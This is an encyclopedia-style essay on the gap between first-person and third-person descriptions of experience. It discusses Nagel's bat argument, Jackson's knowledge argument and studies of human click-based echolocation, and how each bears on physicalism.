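# Perspectival and informational discontinuity between first-person and third-person descriptions of experience

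## What the two discontinuities are

A first-person description of an experience conveys what the experience is like for the person having it. A third-person description covers what happens in that person's body and brain, in terms anyone can learn. Philosophers of mind disagree about how the two are related, and in particular about whether someone with the complete third-person description could work out the first-person one from it. This question remains open even for those who think physical facts determine everything about experience.

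A woman looking at a ripe tomato would say that it looks red. A physiologist studying her at that moment would say that light of mostly long wavelengths reaches her retina, that cells there respond to it in differing degrees, and that signals travel along the optic nerve to parts of the brain that sort colours and prepare her to speak. Both descriptions can be true of the same few seconds. But in her report, "red" stands for how the tomato looks to her. The physiologist's account has no term for that, and includes the word "red" only as a sound she is about to make.

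The usual vocabulary for the two sides goes back to Nagel's *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974). In that paper, an organism counts as conscious if there is something it is like, for the organism itself, to be that organism. This is the *subjective character* of its experience. An *objective description*, by contrast, can be understood from many points of view, by beings with different senses. The physiologist's account is objective in this sense, since a colleague blind from birth could understand all of it. Nagel doubts that any such account could also convey subjective character, and uses bat sonar as the example.

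*Physicalism* is the view that everything is physical or, in contemporary philosophers' wording, that the physical necessitates everything (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015). A physicalist can accept that the tomato looks red to the woman, but holds that the physical facts necessitate its looking red to her.

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1995) named the *hard problem* of consciousness, which is to explain why the brain's processing of light, sound and other stimuli comes with any experience at all. It is hard because a full account of what the brain does, such as telling colours apart and reporting them, seems to leave that question open.

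### Two worlds and a submarine

The terms *perspectival discontinuity* and *informational discontinuity* are part of a physicalist proposal for dissolving the hard problem. Its proponent divides reality into two parts. A *perspective world* is one person's experience, feelings and understanding, together with the first-person perspective in which they occur. The *objective world* is the part of reality that exists, and that people can describe, independently of any such perspective. The perspective world comes first in knowledge, because it is the only thing each of us can access directly, while the objective world is a reasonable assumption that nobody can prove. The objective world comes first causally, because perspective worlds arise within it. Each perspective world then reworks whatever reaches it according to its own history.

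The illustration is a submarine whose crew cannot see a hydroplane in the air. When the plane lands on the water, the crew can detect, locate and describe it by sonar, but what the sonar shows also depends on the water and the resolution of the equipment. The water has its own state, shaped by everything that happened in it before. Similarly, observers above the surface cannot see the submarine or read its sonar, so they land a plane, send signals down, and compare the description that comes back with the plane they know.

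The sonar comparison illustrates informational discontinuity reasonably well but perspectival discontinuity poorly. In informational discontinuity, information is lost, added or transformed as it passes between a subject and the outside world, so even a structure common to both sides is distorted. In perspectival discontinuity, the two descriptions use different basic concepts, and a sentence of one has no equivalent in the other. The sonar operator and a photographer on the quay share basic concepts such as length, shape and position, so an operator who knew enough about the water could correct the sonar chart until it agreed with the photograph. It is hard to see what correction would turn a wiring diagram of the visual brain into the look of a tomato. For this case, the proponent uses a comparison with two mathematical systems that start from different basic terms and axioms, where a statement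 can be derivable without being directly translatable. The strength of this comparison depends on which systems one picks.

Better instruments and better knowledge of how a given brain transforms its inputs would reduce the informational discontinuity, but they could leave the perspectival one unchanged.

### Whether only scientific problems remain

The proponent concludes that physicalists have no philosophical problem of consciousness left to solve. To ask why experience exists at all is to imagine a brain physically identical to the woman's, in identical surroundings, but with no experience. Physicalism rules that out, and the proponent can only tell anyone who keeps asking that this is how the world is. Two scientific problems remain. The first is to reconstruct a person's experience in full from objective descriptions, perhaps by tracing the whole causal history that produced it. This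 may be feasible for simple, controlled systems but practically impossible for a human being. The second is to find the conditions under which experience occurs and describe its structure, by matching patterns in people's reports with patterns in researchers' measurements.

A critic objected that the difference between these two problems is unclear, and that what remains still looks like the hard problem. The proponent answered that the remaining problem is hard only in the ordinary sense. Physicists who accept that dark matter exists try to find out what it consists of, rather than ask why it should exist at all. A scientist inside a black hole might never have the evidence to determine how the universe began, but cosmology would still be a science rather than philosophy.

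The comparison with dark matter is weaker than it looks. Physicists introduced dark matter as whatever produces certain gravitational effects, so explaining what produces them explains dark matter. Similarly, Chalmers argues that someone who grants that DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, but still asks how it manages to be a gene, has misunderstood the word. Yet a person can grant that the brain discriminates and reports colours, and still ask why it experiences them, without making this mistake. Finding the conditions for experience does not obviously help either. Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed in 1990 that oscillations of 35 to 75 hertz in the cerebral cortex are the basis of consciousness. Chalmers replies that even if these oscillations accompany experience, the theory does not explain why they give rise to it.

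The proposal also depends heavily on the meaning of "physical". The proponent applies the word to anything within the same closed network of causes as the objective world, so an experience can be physical even if it can never be described in objective terms. Nagel holds that anything physical must be objective. On that stricter usage, a perspective world that could never be described objectively would not be physical, and the proponent would have abandoned the original view.

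It is also doubtful that science can state everything that remains. *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (Kleiner, 2019) considers aspects of experience that no reasonable method could match between subjects, such as, perhaps, exactly how red looks to each person. Kleiner argues that scientific models cannot include these aspects directly, because researchers have no shared way of referring to them. Models can include relations among them, for instance that orange looks closer to red than to blue. This gives the plan of matching structures a sound basis but would limit it to those relations.

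### Four relations

The critic and the proponent are partly addressing different questions. If physicalism is true, the physical facts fix experience. The critic wants to know how anyone could get from the physical facts to experience by reasoning. These are different relations, and two others are often confused with them.

One set of facts, A, *determines* another, B, when there can be no difference in B without a difference in A. Philosophers then say that B supervenes on A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a perfect forger who copies El Greco's *View of Toledo* down to every microphysical detail. The copy must match the original in size, weight and pigment, because the microphysical details determine these. They do not determine who painted a picture, so the copy can match the original in every such detail without having been painted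 by El Greco.

Supervenience requires only that things cannot differ in one respect without differing in another, which is weaker than the word suggests. For example, two lamps cannot differ in being on without differing in being off, yet no lamp is on because it is off. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* records a similar long-standing worry that such a pattern may merely indicate that one thing determines another, without itself being what does the determining. So a physicalist who says only that experience cannot vary while the physical world stays the same has not yet explained why it cannot.

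*Derivation* is reaching a statement from others by reasoning alone. Someone who knows that the shop shuts at 6:00 and that it is now 6:30 can derive that the shop is shut. Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, use a less obvious case from the philosopher Edmund Gettier. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. In fact, Jones owns no Ford, and Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, but a reader who has the concept of knowledge can tell that it isn't knowledge, without further evidence and although the story never uses the word.

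The same paper sets out what premises one would need to derive everyday truths, such as that water covers much of this planet, from physics. Let P be all the microphysical truths. P does not rule out angels, so one adds T, a "that's all" clause stating that the world contains only what P requires. P and T are like a map without a "you are here" mark, so one adds I, which specifies who one is and what time it is. Let Q be all the truths about what it is like to be each conscious subject at each moment. The precise question about experience is then whether Q follows from P, T and I by reasoning alone.

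Chalmers and Jackson leave that open, but they hold, with some qualifications, that if Q does not follow, physicalism about experience is false. They are replying to Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker, who hold that physicalism could survive. The dispute is over whether one set of facts can determine another that cannot be derived from it. *Blocking the A Priori Passage* raises another objection, which is about the reasoning itself. The reasoning would need *bridge principles*, added statements that link the microphysical vocabulary to the everyday one, and the paper argues that Chalmers and Jackson cannot account for these without making their position trivial.

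*Translation* replaces each term of one vocabulary with an expression from another, so that true statements stay true. Since F = 1.8C + 32, anyone can rewrite "water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit" as "water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius", and convert every other statement of temperature the same way. Nobody has done this for knowledge, and Chalmers and Jackson count four decades of failed attempts to define it in other terms. People could still judge Smith's case without a definition.

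The Smith example supports the proponent of the two discontinuities, since it shows that derivation can succeed where translation fails. But it also shows that a difference in vocabulary can't fully explain why nobody can work out how a tomato looks from an account of the retina, because such a difference doesn't stop anyone from working out that Smith lacks knowledge. Anyone who attributes the gap to concepts has to explain what is special about concepts of how things look. One possibility is the way people acquire them. Readers of Smith's story already have the concept of knowledge, whereas a person may have to see red before having a concept of how red looks.

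A passenger who has never been seasick can read the ship's doctor's notes and work out that the man in the next cabin will refuse dinner and feel better on land. But she cannot imagine what he is going through, however many notes she reads. Nagel distinguishes two ways of imagining. In perceptual imagination, we put ourselves in a state like that of perceiving the thing. In sympathetic imagination, which works only for mental states, we put ourselves in a state like the thing itself. We imagine brain states perceptually and pains sympathetically. Because we can do each independently, we can easily imagine a pain without its brain state, and the link between them would seem accidental even if it were necessary. Imagination is therefore poor evidence about whether brain states determine experiences.

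Physicalists often appeal to the gap between describing and imagining when they discuss Frank Jackson's Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen a colour. They point out that a description of a brain state does not put its reader into that state, and that nobody should have expected it to. *Neither theory provides mechanistic insight into subjective experience* accepts this but argues that the puzzle remains. Geologists can understand an erupting volcano without being in its state. Experience seems to be the only case where fully understanding a state requires being in it, and physicalists need to explain why it seems that way.

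Someone who claims that the physiologist's account of the woman and her tomato leaves something out may mean that it lacks a concept, a piece of information or a fact. If it lacks only a concept, it already covers the same thing in other words, as a chemist's account of H2O covers water. If it lacks information, a better instrument or a longer description would supply it in the account's own vocabulary. A missing fact would be the serious problem for physicalism, because two situations could then match in every detail of the complete objective description and still differ in what it is like to be in them.

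## The bat: experience and point of view

Nagel used the bat to argue that successful scientific reductions, such as lightning to electrical discharge or genes to DNA, give us no idea how we could reduce experience to events in the brain. In a note to the 2024 Oxford edition, he recalls that another philosopher, B. A. Farrell, had asked the question in his paper's title in 1950 and dismissed the difficulty it raises for materialism.

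Bats suit Nagel's argument because they are mammals like us but perceive the world very differently. Since they are mammals, few people doubt that they have experiences, as some would with wasps or flounders. Most bats perceive the world mainly by sonar. They emit rapid, high-frequency cries and detect the echoes, which lets them judge distance, size, shape, motion and texture about as precisely as we do by sight. Nagel can imagine, up to a point, having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and spending the day upside down in an attic. He wants to know what it is like for the bat, but this tells him only what it would be like for him to behave like one.

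We can guess from a bat's body and behaviour that it feels some kind of pain, fear and hunger, and that its sonar is a form of three-dimensional forward perception. Nagel thinks its experiences also have a specific character that we cannot conceive. He answers the suspicion that no such character exists by pointing out that Martians unable to imagine human experience might conclude the same about us, and we know they would be wrong.

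### What reduction leaves behind

When scientists reduce something familiar, they move away from how it appears to creatures like us. People first identified lightning by its flash, but physicists now describe it as an electrical discharge, in terms of effects that instruments can register without relying on sight. Nagel imagines a Martian scientist who cannot see. The Martian could never have the human concept of lightning, which is tied to how lightning looks, but could still understand lightning, because the flash is only our way of detecting something that exists apart from it. Humans and the Martian can set aside how they each perceive the discharge and still discuss the same thing.

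The physicists who discovered that sound is a wave in air explained the wave but not how it sounds to a listener. This does no harm in physics, since they can treat the sound as heard as an effect on listeners' minds and leave it to whoever studies minds. A theory of the mind can't leave it out, because how things look and sound is what such a theory has to explain. Someone who describes a bat's sonar in terms that would suit any observer has left out what it is like for the bat.

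In outline, Nagel argues that a physicalist theory must account for the subjective character of experience. It cannot replace that character with a definition in terms of behaviour or function, because a robot with no experience might satisfy the definition too. We can fully understand subjective character only from the point of view of the creature that has the experience, or of one sufficiently like it. Reduction makes a description less dependent on any particular point of view, so trying to reduce experience takes us away from what we wanted to understand.

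Physicalists are most likely to resist the claim about points of view. They can agree that a person's idea of pain depends on having felt pain, but say that the Martian may still be able to observe the pain itself, as a process in the brain. Nagel asks what would be left of what it is like to be a bat if one took away the bat's point of view. This is a good question, but asking it does not refute physicalists, who might one day answer it with a better theory.

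Nagel's conclusion is milder than its reputation. He claims only that we do not yet understand how physicalism could be true, and writes that it would be a mistake to infer that it is false. To understand a sentence like "Pain is a brain process", we need some idea of how its two terms could refer to a single thing. The familiar word "is" makes the sentence look clear even when we lack that idea. A pre-Socratic philosopher told that matter is energy would have had no idea how the two could be the same thing.

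We might have evidence that a claim is true without understanding how it could be. Suppose someone who has never heard of metamorphosis locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe, opens it weeks later and finds a butterfly. He has reason to believe that the butterfly is or was the caterpillar, but no idea how that could be so. Nagel suggests that we may be in this position with physicalism, and thinks we have some reason to believe that sensations are physical processes. The bat argument is therefore that nobody can see how to derive a bat's experience from facts about its brain, which leaves open whether the brain determines that experience.

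### A shared point of view

A point of view, in Nagel's sense, is a type that many individuals can share. He explicitly sets aside the privacy of experience, though readers often take his argument to rest on it. One person can know and say what another's headache is like, and in that respect facts about experience are perfectly objective. But only someone similar enough to the person with the headache can understand the description from the inside as well as from the outside, and in this sense they are subjective.

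Nagel puts the boundary in a different place from the proposal behind the two discontinuities, which gives every person a separate perspective world. His boundary can fall between two people, such as himself and someone deaf and blind from birth, but people are usually on the same side of it. It is also a matter of degree, since we understand other people partly and other species less, depending on how much they differ from us.

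Nagel argues that even to form a conception of the bat's experience, one would have to take up its point of view, and anyone who can do that only roughly will have only a rough conception. He says in a note that he is not raising a problem about whether we can know what it is like to be a bat. Andrew Lee's *Objective Phenomenology* gives a contrasting case. It might be impossible to know whether the universe contains a prime number of electrons, but we understand perfectly well what it would be for it to do so. With the bat, we lack a clear hypothesis whose truth we could wonder about.

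The bat is a case of perspectival discontinuity. A complete recording of every nerve impulse in the bat's brain would supply any information the zoologist lacked, but not the concept needed to understand the bat's experience. Frank Jackson objected that this shows only the limits of our imagination, which physicalists never promised to overcome. He designed the case of Mary partly to avoid this problem.

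### Describing sight to someone who has never seen

At the end of the 1974 paper, Nagel proposes leaving the brain aside for a while and developing an *objective phenomenology*, a way of describing experiences that does not depend on empathy or imagination. It would convey at least part of their subjective character to beings who could never have them. He suggests starting by explaining to a person blind from birth what it is like to see. He thinks comparisons between the senses, such as that red is like the sound of a trumpet, are of little use for this, and that anyone who has both seen red and heard a trumpet will agree. He considers it more promising to describe the structure of perception.

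One could begin by telling a woman blind from birth that sight lets people perceive many things at once, at a distance. It covers a region in front of the face, which shifts when the head turns. It works along straight lines, so a near object hides what is directly behind it, much as a stick pushed forward stops at the first thing it meets. An object takes up less of the visual field as it moves away, and a coin held close to the eye can hide a house. People see finer detail in the middle of the field than towards the edges.

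She could understand all of this from touch and geometry. She would also learn from it something about seeing itself, beyond the optics of the eye. She could work out that railway tracks will appear to a sighted friend to converge in the distance, and that the friend will miss a gesture made behind his back. One could add that colours fill the visual field and resemble one another in an orderly way that researchers can chart, and she could memorise the chart. But if she then asked what the colours look like, there would be nothing more to tell her. Nagel expects that one would reach "a blank wall eventually", without saying where, and this seems the most likely place.

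He still hopes for two benefits. Any aspects of experience that we could describe in this way might be easier to explain in physical terms. Sighted people might also learn something about their own vision, which they seldom examine because they find it so easy to talk about.

Few philosophers took up the proposal directly. Lee defends a limited version of it and defines its terms more exactly. A point of view is a set of capacities for having experiences, and a fact is objective if understanding it requires no particular set of these capacities. Most facts about what experiences are like are not objective in this sense, because of how we acquire the concepts for them. We can attend to experiences we have had and generalise from them. We can extrapolate, for example to a shade of blue we have never seen that falls among shades we know. We can also combine familiar experiences, so that someone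 who has never seen red while hearing a trumpet can still conceive of doing both. None of these methods would let a human being conceive of an experience made up entirely of unfamiliar qualities.

Lee argues that facts about the structure of experience are an exception. A structural fact identifies something as an experience and describes its form, such as how many dimensions it varies along or whether it is part of another experience. Understanding such a fact requires the general concept of experience, which anything with a point of view can acquire, and concepts such as number, part and magnitude, which mathematics and physics also require. Suppose we learned that an alien species had one class of experiences with exactly the structure of human colour experience, and another that varied without limit along seven dimensions. We would still know nothing about the qualities of these experiences,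 but we would have ruled out many possibilities. We could understand the description without having had a seven-dimensional experience, just as people understand the idea of a trillion-dimensional space without having experienced one.

Lee defends the claim that such a diagram can describe what an experience is like. Lee argues that much of our knowledge of the physical world is also knowledge of structure, and that it would be absurd to conclude that physicists have discovered hardly any physical facts. This is a reasonable answer, but the diagram still depends heavily on its label. Lee accepts that things which are not experiences can have exactly the same structure, so only the word "experience" written on the alien diagram makes it a description of experience, and readers have to supply the meaning of that word from their own case.

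More surprisingly, Lee claims that we could not derive even these structural facts from physics. Suppose we know every physical fact about a creature and also know that it is conscious. One hypothesis is that its experiences vary along a single dimension and have no parts, and another is that they vary along ten dimensions and have many parts. Lee holds that what we know entails neither hypothesis, though it may make one of them more plausible. Given that the creature is conscious, both hypotheses use only concepts that we already have and that physicists also use. If Lee is right, a difference in concepts cannot fully explain why we are unable to derive facts about the experience from the physical description.

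Some physicalists would reject the example. They would say that if a conscious creature can tell stimuli apart in ten independent ways, remember the differences and act on them, then its experience has ten dimensions. This assumes a bridge principle linking what a creature can discriminate with what it experiences. The principle is not obviously true, because people also respond to differences they are not conscious of, but it may still be useful to researchers. Lee expects them to need such principles, together with inference to the best explanation, as much for studying the structure of experience as for studying its quality.

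### What the bat's brain might reveal

Nagel gives only a sentence or two to how bats process echoes. In *What is it Like to Be Boring and Myopic?* (1993), the philosopher Kathleen Akins examines the neuroscience in detail. She argues that such objective study can bring us closer to an animal's subjective experience, whereas Nagel expected it to lead us away. She thinks it might even reveal that the bat has no point of view, because a bat may lack the capacity to represent the world as containing objective particulars, which are individual things that exist independently of its perceiving them.

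Akins and Nagel use "point of view" differently, so her conclusion does not contradict his as directly as it seems to. For Nagel, a bat has a point of view if there is something it is like to be one. For Akins, it must also be able to represent a world of objects. A creature might feel pain and hunger and hear echoes without sorting any of this into objects, and Nagel would still say there was something it was like to be that creature. Showing that bats cannot represent objects would show that they lack experience only if nothing could have experiences without representing objects, and many people would deny that this is true of newborn babies.

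Akins has a stronger case against what Nagel says we already know about bats. Nagel describes their sonar as three-dimensional forward perception because of how bats are built and how they behave. If neuroscientists found that a bat's brain never assembles echoes into objects laid out in space, they would show that this description is wrong. They would also improve our conception of what it is like to be a bat without anyone taking up a bat's point of view. We would expect this sort of progress given Lee's structural facts, though it depends on the same kind of bridge principle between what the brain represents and what the animal experiences.

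Akins observes in *A bat without qualities?* (1993) that someone who grants that science can shed light on an alien point of view may still suppose that it reveals only the shape of the experience and leaves out its tone or shading. She answers that we cannot tell in advance what science will reveal. This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks they know exactly where the limits of science lie. It is a weaker objection to Nagel, who claimed only that no conception now available to us shows how the reduction could be done.

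### People who learn to echolocate

In the note where he denies that his problem is about knowledge, Nagel mentions that some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking with their mouths or tapping a cane. He suggests that someone who knew what that was like might be able to imagine roughly what a bat's far more refined sonar is like. This is a considerable concession, because he says in the main text that bat sonar does not work like any sense we have.

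Human echolocation can be very precise. Thaler, De Vos and colleagues (2019), in *Human Click-Based Echolocation of Distance*, tested eight blind people who had used mouth clicks daily for more than three years. The participants could detect a 3-centimetre change in the distance of a disc half a metre away, and a 7-centimetre change at a metre and a half.

Sighted people can also learn to echolocate, and so can people who start as adults. In *Depth Echolocation Learnt by Novice Sighted People* (Tonelli, Brayda and Gori, 2016), beginners judged depth from the echoes of sounds they made with their tongues or hands. The most thorough training study so far, *Human click-based echolocation* (Norman, Dodsworth and colleagues, 2021), trained 14 sighted and 12 blind people, aged 21 to 79, in 20 sessions of two to three hours over ten weeks. Participants with any sight wore blindfolds for the laboratory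 tasks.

In one task, the trainees stood in front of two discs, one above the other, and had to say which was larger, first by guessing without clicking and then after clicking for up to 14 seconds. In another, they had to say whether a long board was upright, level, or slanting left or right. They also steered through virtual mazes with a keyboard while listening to recorded clicks and echoes, and spent half an hour of every session finding their way around real corridors, gardens and streets.

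| Task | At the start | At the end | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger disc, with clicks | 54% correct | 79% correct | 50% |
| Orientation of the board | 38% correct | 69% correct | 25% |
| Virtual mazes completed (sessions 1 to 14) | 62% | 94% | – |

These figures understate the improvement in the first two tasks, since the researchers moved people further from the target once they did well. Without clicks, the trainees did no better than chance at picking the larger disc in any of the 20 sessions. In the last two sessions they also did about as well in new mirror-image mazes as in the ones they had practised, so they had not simply memorised the turns. The blind trainees had no advantage over the sighted ones, who scored higher on the discs in the final session (84% against 74%) but were also younger on average. The blind trainees' improvement did not come simply from better listening,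 since Thaler and Norman (2021) report in *No effect of 10-week training in click-based echolocation on auditory localization* that the training did not change how well blind people locate ordinary sounds.

Ordinary adults can learn within a few months to perceive the size and orientation of silent objects by sonar, but this is less informative about what it is like to do so. Norman and colleagues measured how often people were right. In a survey three months later, the blind trainees answered questions about their mobility, independence and wellbeing, but none about what the echoes were like. All 12 reported better mobility, 10 reported greater independence and 10 reported better wellbeing. Without a group trained in some other skill, it is hard to tell how much of this came from echolocation.

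A few answers touch on it anyway. One man used to bang his head on a kitchen cupboard door whenever someone left it open. He said that now he clicks and "I can just hear it." He seems to perceive the door rather than work out from the echo that a door must be there. Another trainee compared the training to learning a new language. These remarks are suggestive, but they mostly concern where things are, which is the structural part of the experience and the easiest to put into words.

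Norman, Hartley and Thaler (2024), in *Changes in primary visual and auditory cortex of blind and sighted adults*, scanned the same 26 people before and after the training, while they listened to recorded clicks with and without echoes. Before training, the primary visual cortex responded about equally to both. Afterwards it responded slightly more to clicks with echoes, by 0.089% of the signal on the left side and 0.072% on the right. The response increased in only 15 of the 26 people on the left side and 16 on the right, and the size of the change did not correlate with how much their performance had improved. Even a large effect would not have shown that echolocation had begun to feel a little like seeing, because we cannot tell from the location of brain activity what it is like to have it unless we already have a principle connecting the two.

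Ten weeks is also a short training period. *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Evidence Accumulation in Human Click-Based Echolocation* is a study of four blind experts who had practised for between 11 and about 57 years. What a trainee hears after 20 sessions may be a poor guide to what these experts hear, and an even poorer guide to what a bat hears.

The training studies show that some of the distance between us and the bat is a matter of practice, so Nagel's "limits of our nature" are wider than his example suggests. A person who has learned to click has something to extrapolate from. The extrapolation might reach the bat if its sonar varies along the same dimensions as human echo-hearing, only more finely, but not if it has qualities of its own that no amount of clicking would produce. Performance scores cannot settle which is the case. But the trainees gained whatever conception they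 now have by clicking and listening for 40 hours or more, which amounts to moving into a new point of view. No one in the study tried to gain it by reading about acoustics. Nagel could therefore accept all these results and regard the trainees as having moved a little way towards the bat by the only route he thought possible.

### One property under two descriptions

The 2024 edition adds a second essay, based on a lecture from the previous year, in which Nagel says what he thinks a solution might look like. In the preface, he also explains that he meant science would have to expand beyond the kind of objectivity that suits physics, not that consciousness was beyond scientific understanding altogether, as some people took him to mean.

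He still holds that our concepts of mind and body are irreducibly distinct. He sees no contradiction in supposing that an organism has no inner life, however elaborate the description of its behaviour, function and chemistry. But he now declines to infer that mind and body are distinct things, or even that an organism's mental and physical properties are distinct. He suspects that a conscious state and the corresponding brain state are two aspects of one thing for which we have no concept yet, and that our mental and physical concepts each describe it incompletely. The link between the two states would then be necessary, and would seem accidental only because of what each concept leaves out.

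Physics offers a partial precedent. The temperature and pressure of a gas kept at constant volume necessarily rise and fall together, because both depend on the kinetic energy of the molecules, though they might seem to be separate properties that are merely regularly connected. The precedent is only partial because temperature, pressure and molecules are all physical. The property underlying the mind would be neither mental nor physical in the usual sense, yet would necessarily have both mental and physical aspects.

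Nagel uses the example of thirst. Dehydration causes thirst only through detectors that monitor the blood, and thirst causes drinking only through nerves and muscles that move the hand to the glass. Any of these could be different or missing while the thirst stayed the same. He proposes following the causes inward from dehydration to where they end, and the effects back from drinking to where they begin. This would lead to a central state whose tendency to produce drinking no longer depends on anything in between, and thirst would be what that state is like from the inside. Both a physiologist's description of the state and the thirsty person's would be true but incomplete.

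On this view, no one will ever translate the language of experience into that of physiology, or derive one from the other. Someone who had the missing concept might derive both from a third description. That would explain how the physical facts and the facts about experience could be so closely connected even though neither vocabulary contains the other. It would also mean that the ordinary concept of the physical is too narrow, which many physicalists would regard as giving up their position.

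Nagel calls this pure speculation and points out that one cannot create the missing concept just by defining it as "whatever is both mental and physical". It would have to come from a theory that explained things no other theory could explain as well. His proposal therefore depends on consciousness, or something more basic that brings consciousness with it, being essential to explaining behaviour. He concedes that if physiologists can explain equally well, in purely physical terms, how a dry throat leads someone to drink, we would have no more reason to believe in his single property than in two separate ones that merely occur together.

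## Mary: complete physical knowledge without colour

Frank Jackson introduced the scientist Mary in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). He argued that, despite her complete physical knowledge, she would learn something when she first saw red, and that physicalism is therefore false. Philosophers call this the *knowledge argument*. Mary is human, unlike the bat, and her science is complete, so neither an alien nervous system nor a gap in research can explain what she lacks. Jackson defended the argument for years and then gave it up.

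The underlying idea is older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* recounts that in 1925 C. D. Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical skill who could perceive the structure of atoms. The archangel would know exactly what ammonia does to the lining of the nose and the nerves behind it, but could not predict its smell without having smelled it or heard about it from someone who had. Crane's *The knowledge argument is an argument about knowledge* cites a shorter version from 1927, in which Bertrand Russell wrote that a blind man can know the whole of physics, but a man who can see knows things that the blind man cannot, so those things are not part of physics.

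A physicalist can simply deny that the archangel would be at a loss, and then neither side has anything more to say. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, the main advantage of Mary's case is that it avoids this stalemate. Mary changes in the course of the story, so anyone who thinks she knew all along how red looks has to explain why she seems to find out when she leaves her room.

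### Fred's tomatoes and Mary's television

Jackson wrote the first draft as a lunchtime talk for the psychology department at Monash University. In an interview with Garvey (2011), *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist*, he recalls that the department invited him to explain why he was a dualist, since few were left. A dualist in this sense holds that experiences have non-physical properties, which Jackson called *qualia*. His examples include the hurtfulness of pains and the smell of a rose. He found it obvious that no physical description captures the smell of a rose, but many of his colleagues did not, so he looked for premises they would accept.

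His broad notion of physical information covers whatever physics, chemistry and biology tell us, and anything a clever enough person could deduce from that. This includes the *functional role* of a state, meaning its typical causes and effects.

Jackson begins by imagining Fred, who has better colour vision than anyone on record. Fred sorts a batch of ripe tomatoes into two groups. If someone blindfolds him, shuffles the tomatoes and removes the blindfold, he sorts them into the same two groups. He says they have two colours, red1 and red2, which look as different to him as yellow and blue. Physiologists find that his visual system separates two bands of wavelengths within the red part of the spectrum as sharply as ours separates yellow from blue. Jackson thinks we should accept that Fred sees a colour we cannot see. Otherwise we would be like the blind villagers in an H. G. Wells story,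 who decide that a sighted visitor has a knack for winning fights and avoiding ditches but deny that he can see.

We could learn everything about Fred's eyes, brain, behaviour and history and still not know what his extra colour looks like. Suppose surgeons discovered how to give everyone a visual system like his. Jackson expects that people would be excited to find out at last what Fred had been struggling to tell them. But they already had all the physical information about him, so there must have been more to know.

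Jackson uses Mary to make the same point with ordinary people and familiar colours. She specialises in the neurophysiology of vision but has to investigate the world from a black-and-white room through a black-and-white television. She discovers which combinations of wavelengths from the sky stimulate the retina, and how the nervous system then contracts the vocal cords and pushes air from the lungs so that a person says the sky is blue. One day someone lets her out or gives her a colour television. It seems obvious to Jackson that she will learn something about the world and about how other people see it.

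Mary can receive the whole third-person description of colour vision through a black-and-white television. A lecturer can write a wavelength on a blackboard as a number, and a diagram of a cone cell does not need colour, so removing the colours from the broadcast does not create an informational discontinuity. Jackson jokes that otherwise the Open University, which taught its students by broadcast, would have needed colour television. If Mary still lacks something, a clearer transmission of the same description will not provide it.

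### The argument in three steps

Jackson restated the argument in *What Mary Didn't Know* (1986), a reply to the philosopher Paul Churchland. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Before she leaves the room, Mary has all the physical knowledge about other people that anyone could have.
2. She does not yet know everything about them, because she learns something about them when she leaves.
3. So some truths about other people, and about Mary herself, are missing from the physical story.

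The conclusion counts against physicalism only if physicalists must regard complete physical knowledge as complete knowledge. Jackson argues that they must, because they hold that the world is entirely physical, not just largely so. If complete physical knowledge left something out, our world would differ from a possible world that matched it physically and contained nothing else, and the difference could only be nonphysical.

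A physicalist might answer that the physical facts can determine how red looks without allowing Mary to derive it. Jackson addressed this in a 1995 postscript, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. No one can deduce that water covers most of the planet from the premise that H2O does, taken alone. He thinks this is because the premise is only a fragment of the physical story. The deduction succeeds if one adds that H2O is what fills the lakes and oceans, looks clear and has little taste. Similarly, if physicalism is true, one should be able to deduce the psychological story from a rich enough physical story, and Mary has the richest one possible. Jackson later defended this view at length with Chalmers, and it matters for his change of mind.

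Jackson also tries to prevent three misunderstandings, one of which is about imagination. Churchland had taken him to say that Mary could not imagine what seeing red is like. Jackson replies that the argument is about what she knows, and that she may well be able to imagine it. He adds that people need imagination when they lack knowledge, and that if physicalism were true, Mary would lack no knowledge and so would not need to imagine what seeing red is like.

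The argument also does not depend on substituting one name for another. Someone may know that the morning star is a planet without knowing that the evening star is, although both are Venus. Even someone who knows that they are the same may fail to draw the conclusion. If Mary's ignorance were like this, she could remedy it by reasoning further from what she already knew. Jackson finds it very hard to believe that, on seeing a tomato, she would think she could have worked out what seeing red is like with a few more inferences. The whole argument depends on this judgement. He admits that he cannot prove his premises and claims only that they are highly plausible.

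The last misunderstanding is about whose experiences Mary learns about. Jackson's argument concerns other people, who had been seeing red all the time she was studying them. When she sees her first ripe tomato, he says, she will realise that their experiences had a feature that was conspicuous to them and hidden from her. A physicalist can accept that she also learns facts about her own experience of red, because there were no such facts for her to know until she had one.

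Mary takes two steps at once. A variant by the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates them. Marianna leaves her black-and-white room for another containing red chairs, blue tables and abstract paintings, but nothing whose usual colour she could know from her studies. She then looks at a red, a blue, a green and a yellow slide, and wonders which has the colour that other people see in a clear sky. She may well guess wrong. She now has *phenomenal concepts*, which are concepts of experiences acquired by having those experiences, so she can ask a question she could not have asked before. She learns the answer only when she goes outside and looks at the sky.

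### How Jackson's complaint differs from Nagel's

Jackson insists that his complaint is about a property of Fred's experience, not about our inability to know what it is like to be Fred. Fred knows that he himself is seeing the new colour, and nobody else can have that knowledge, because nobody else is Fred. Physicalists and dualists should agree about this. If we found out what the extra colour looks like, we would know more about Fred but still not know what it is like to be him.

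Jackson also takes Nagel to be raising a problem about extrapolation. On this reading, we can work out a missing shade of blue from its neighbours, as David Hume thought, but bats are too unlike us for us to work out their experiences from our own. Jackson replies that if physicalism were true, we would not need to extrapolate to Fred's new colour, since the physical information would already have told us what it looks like.

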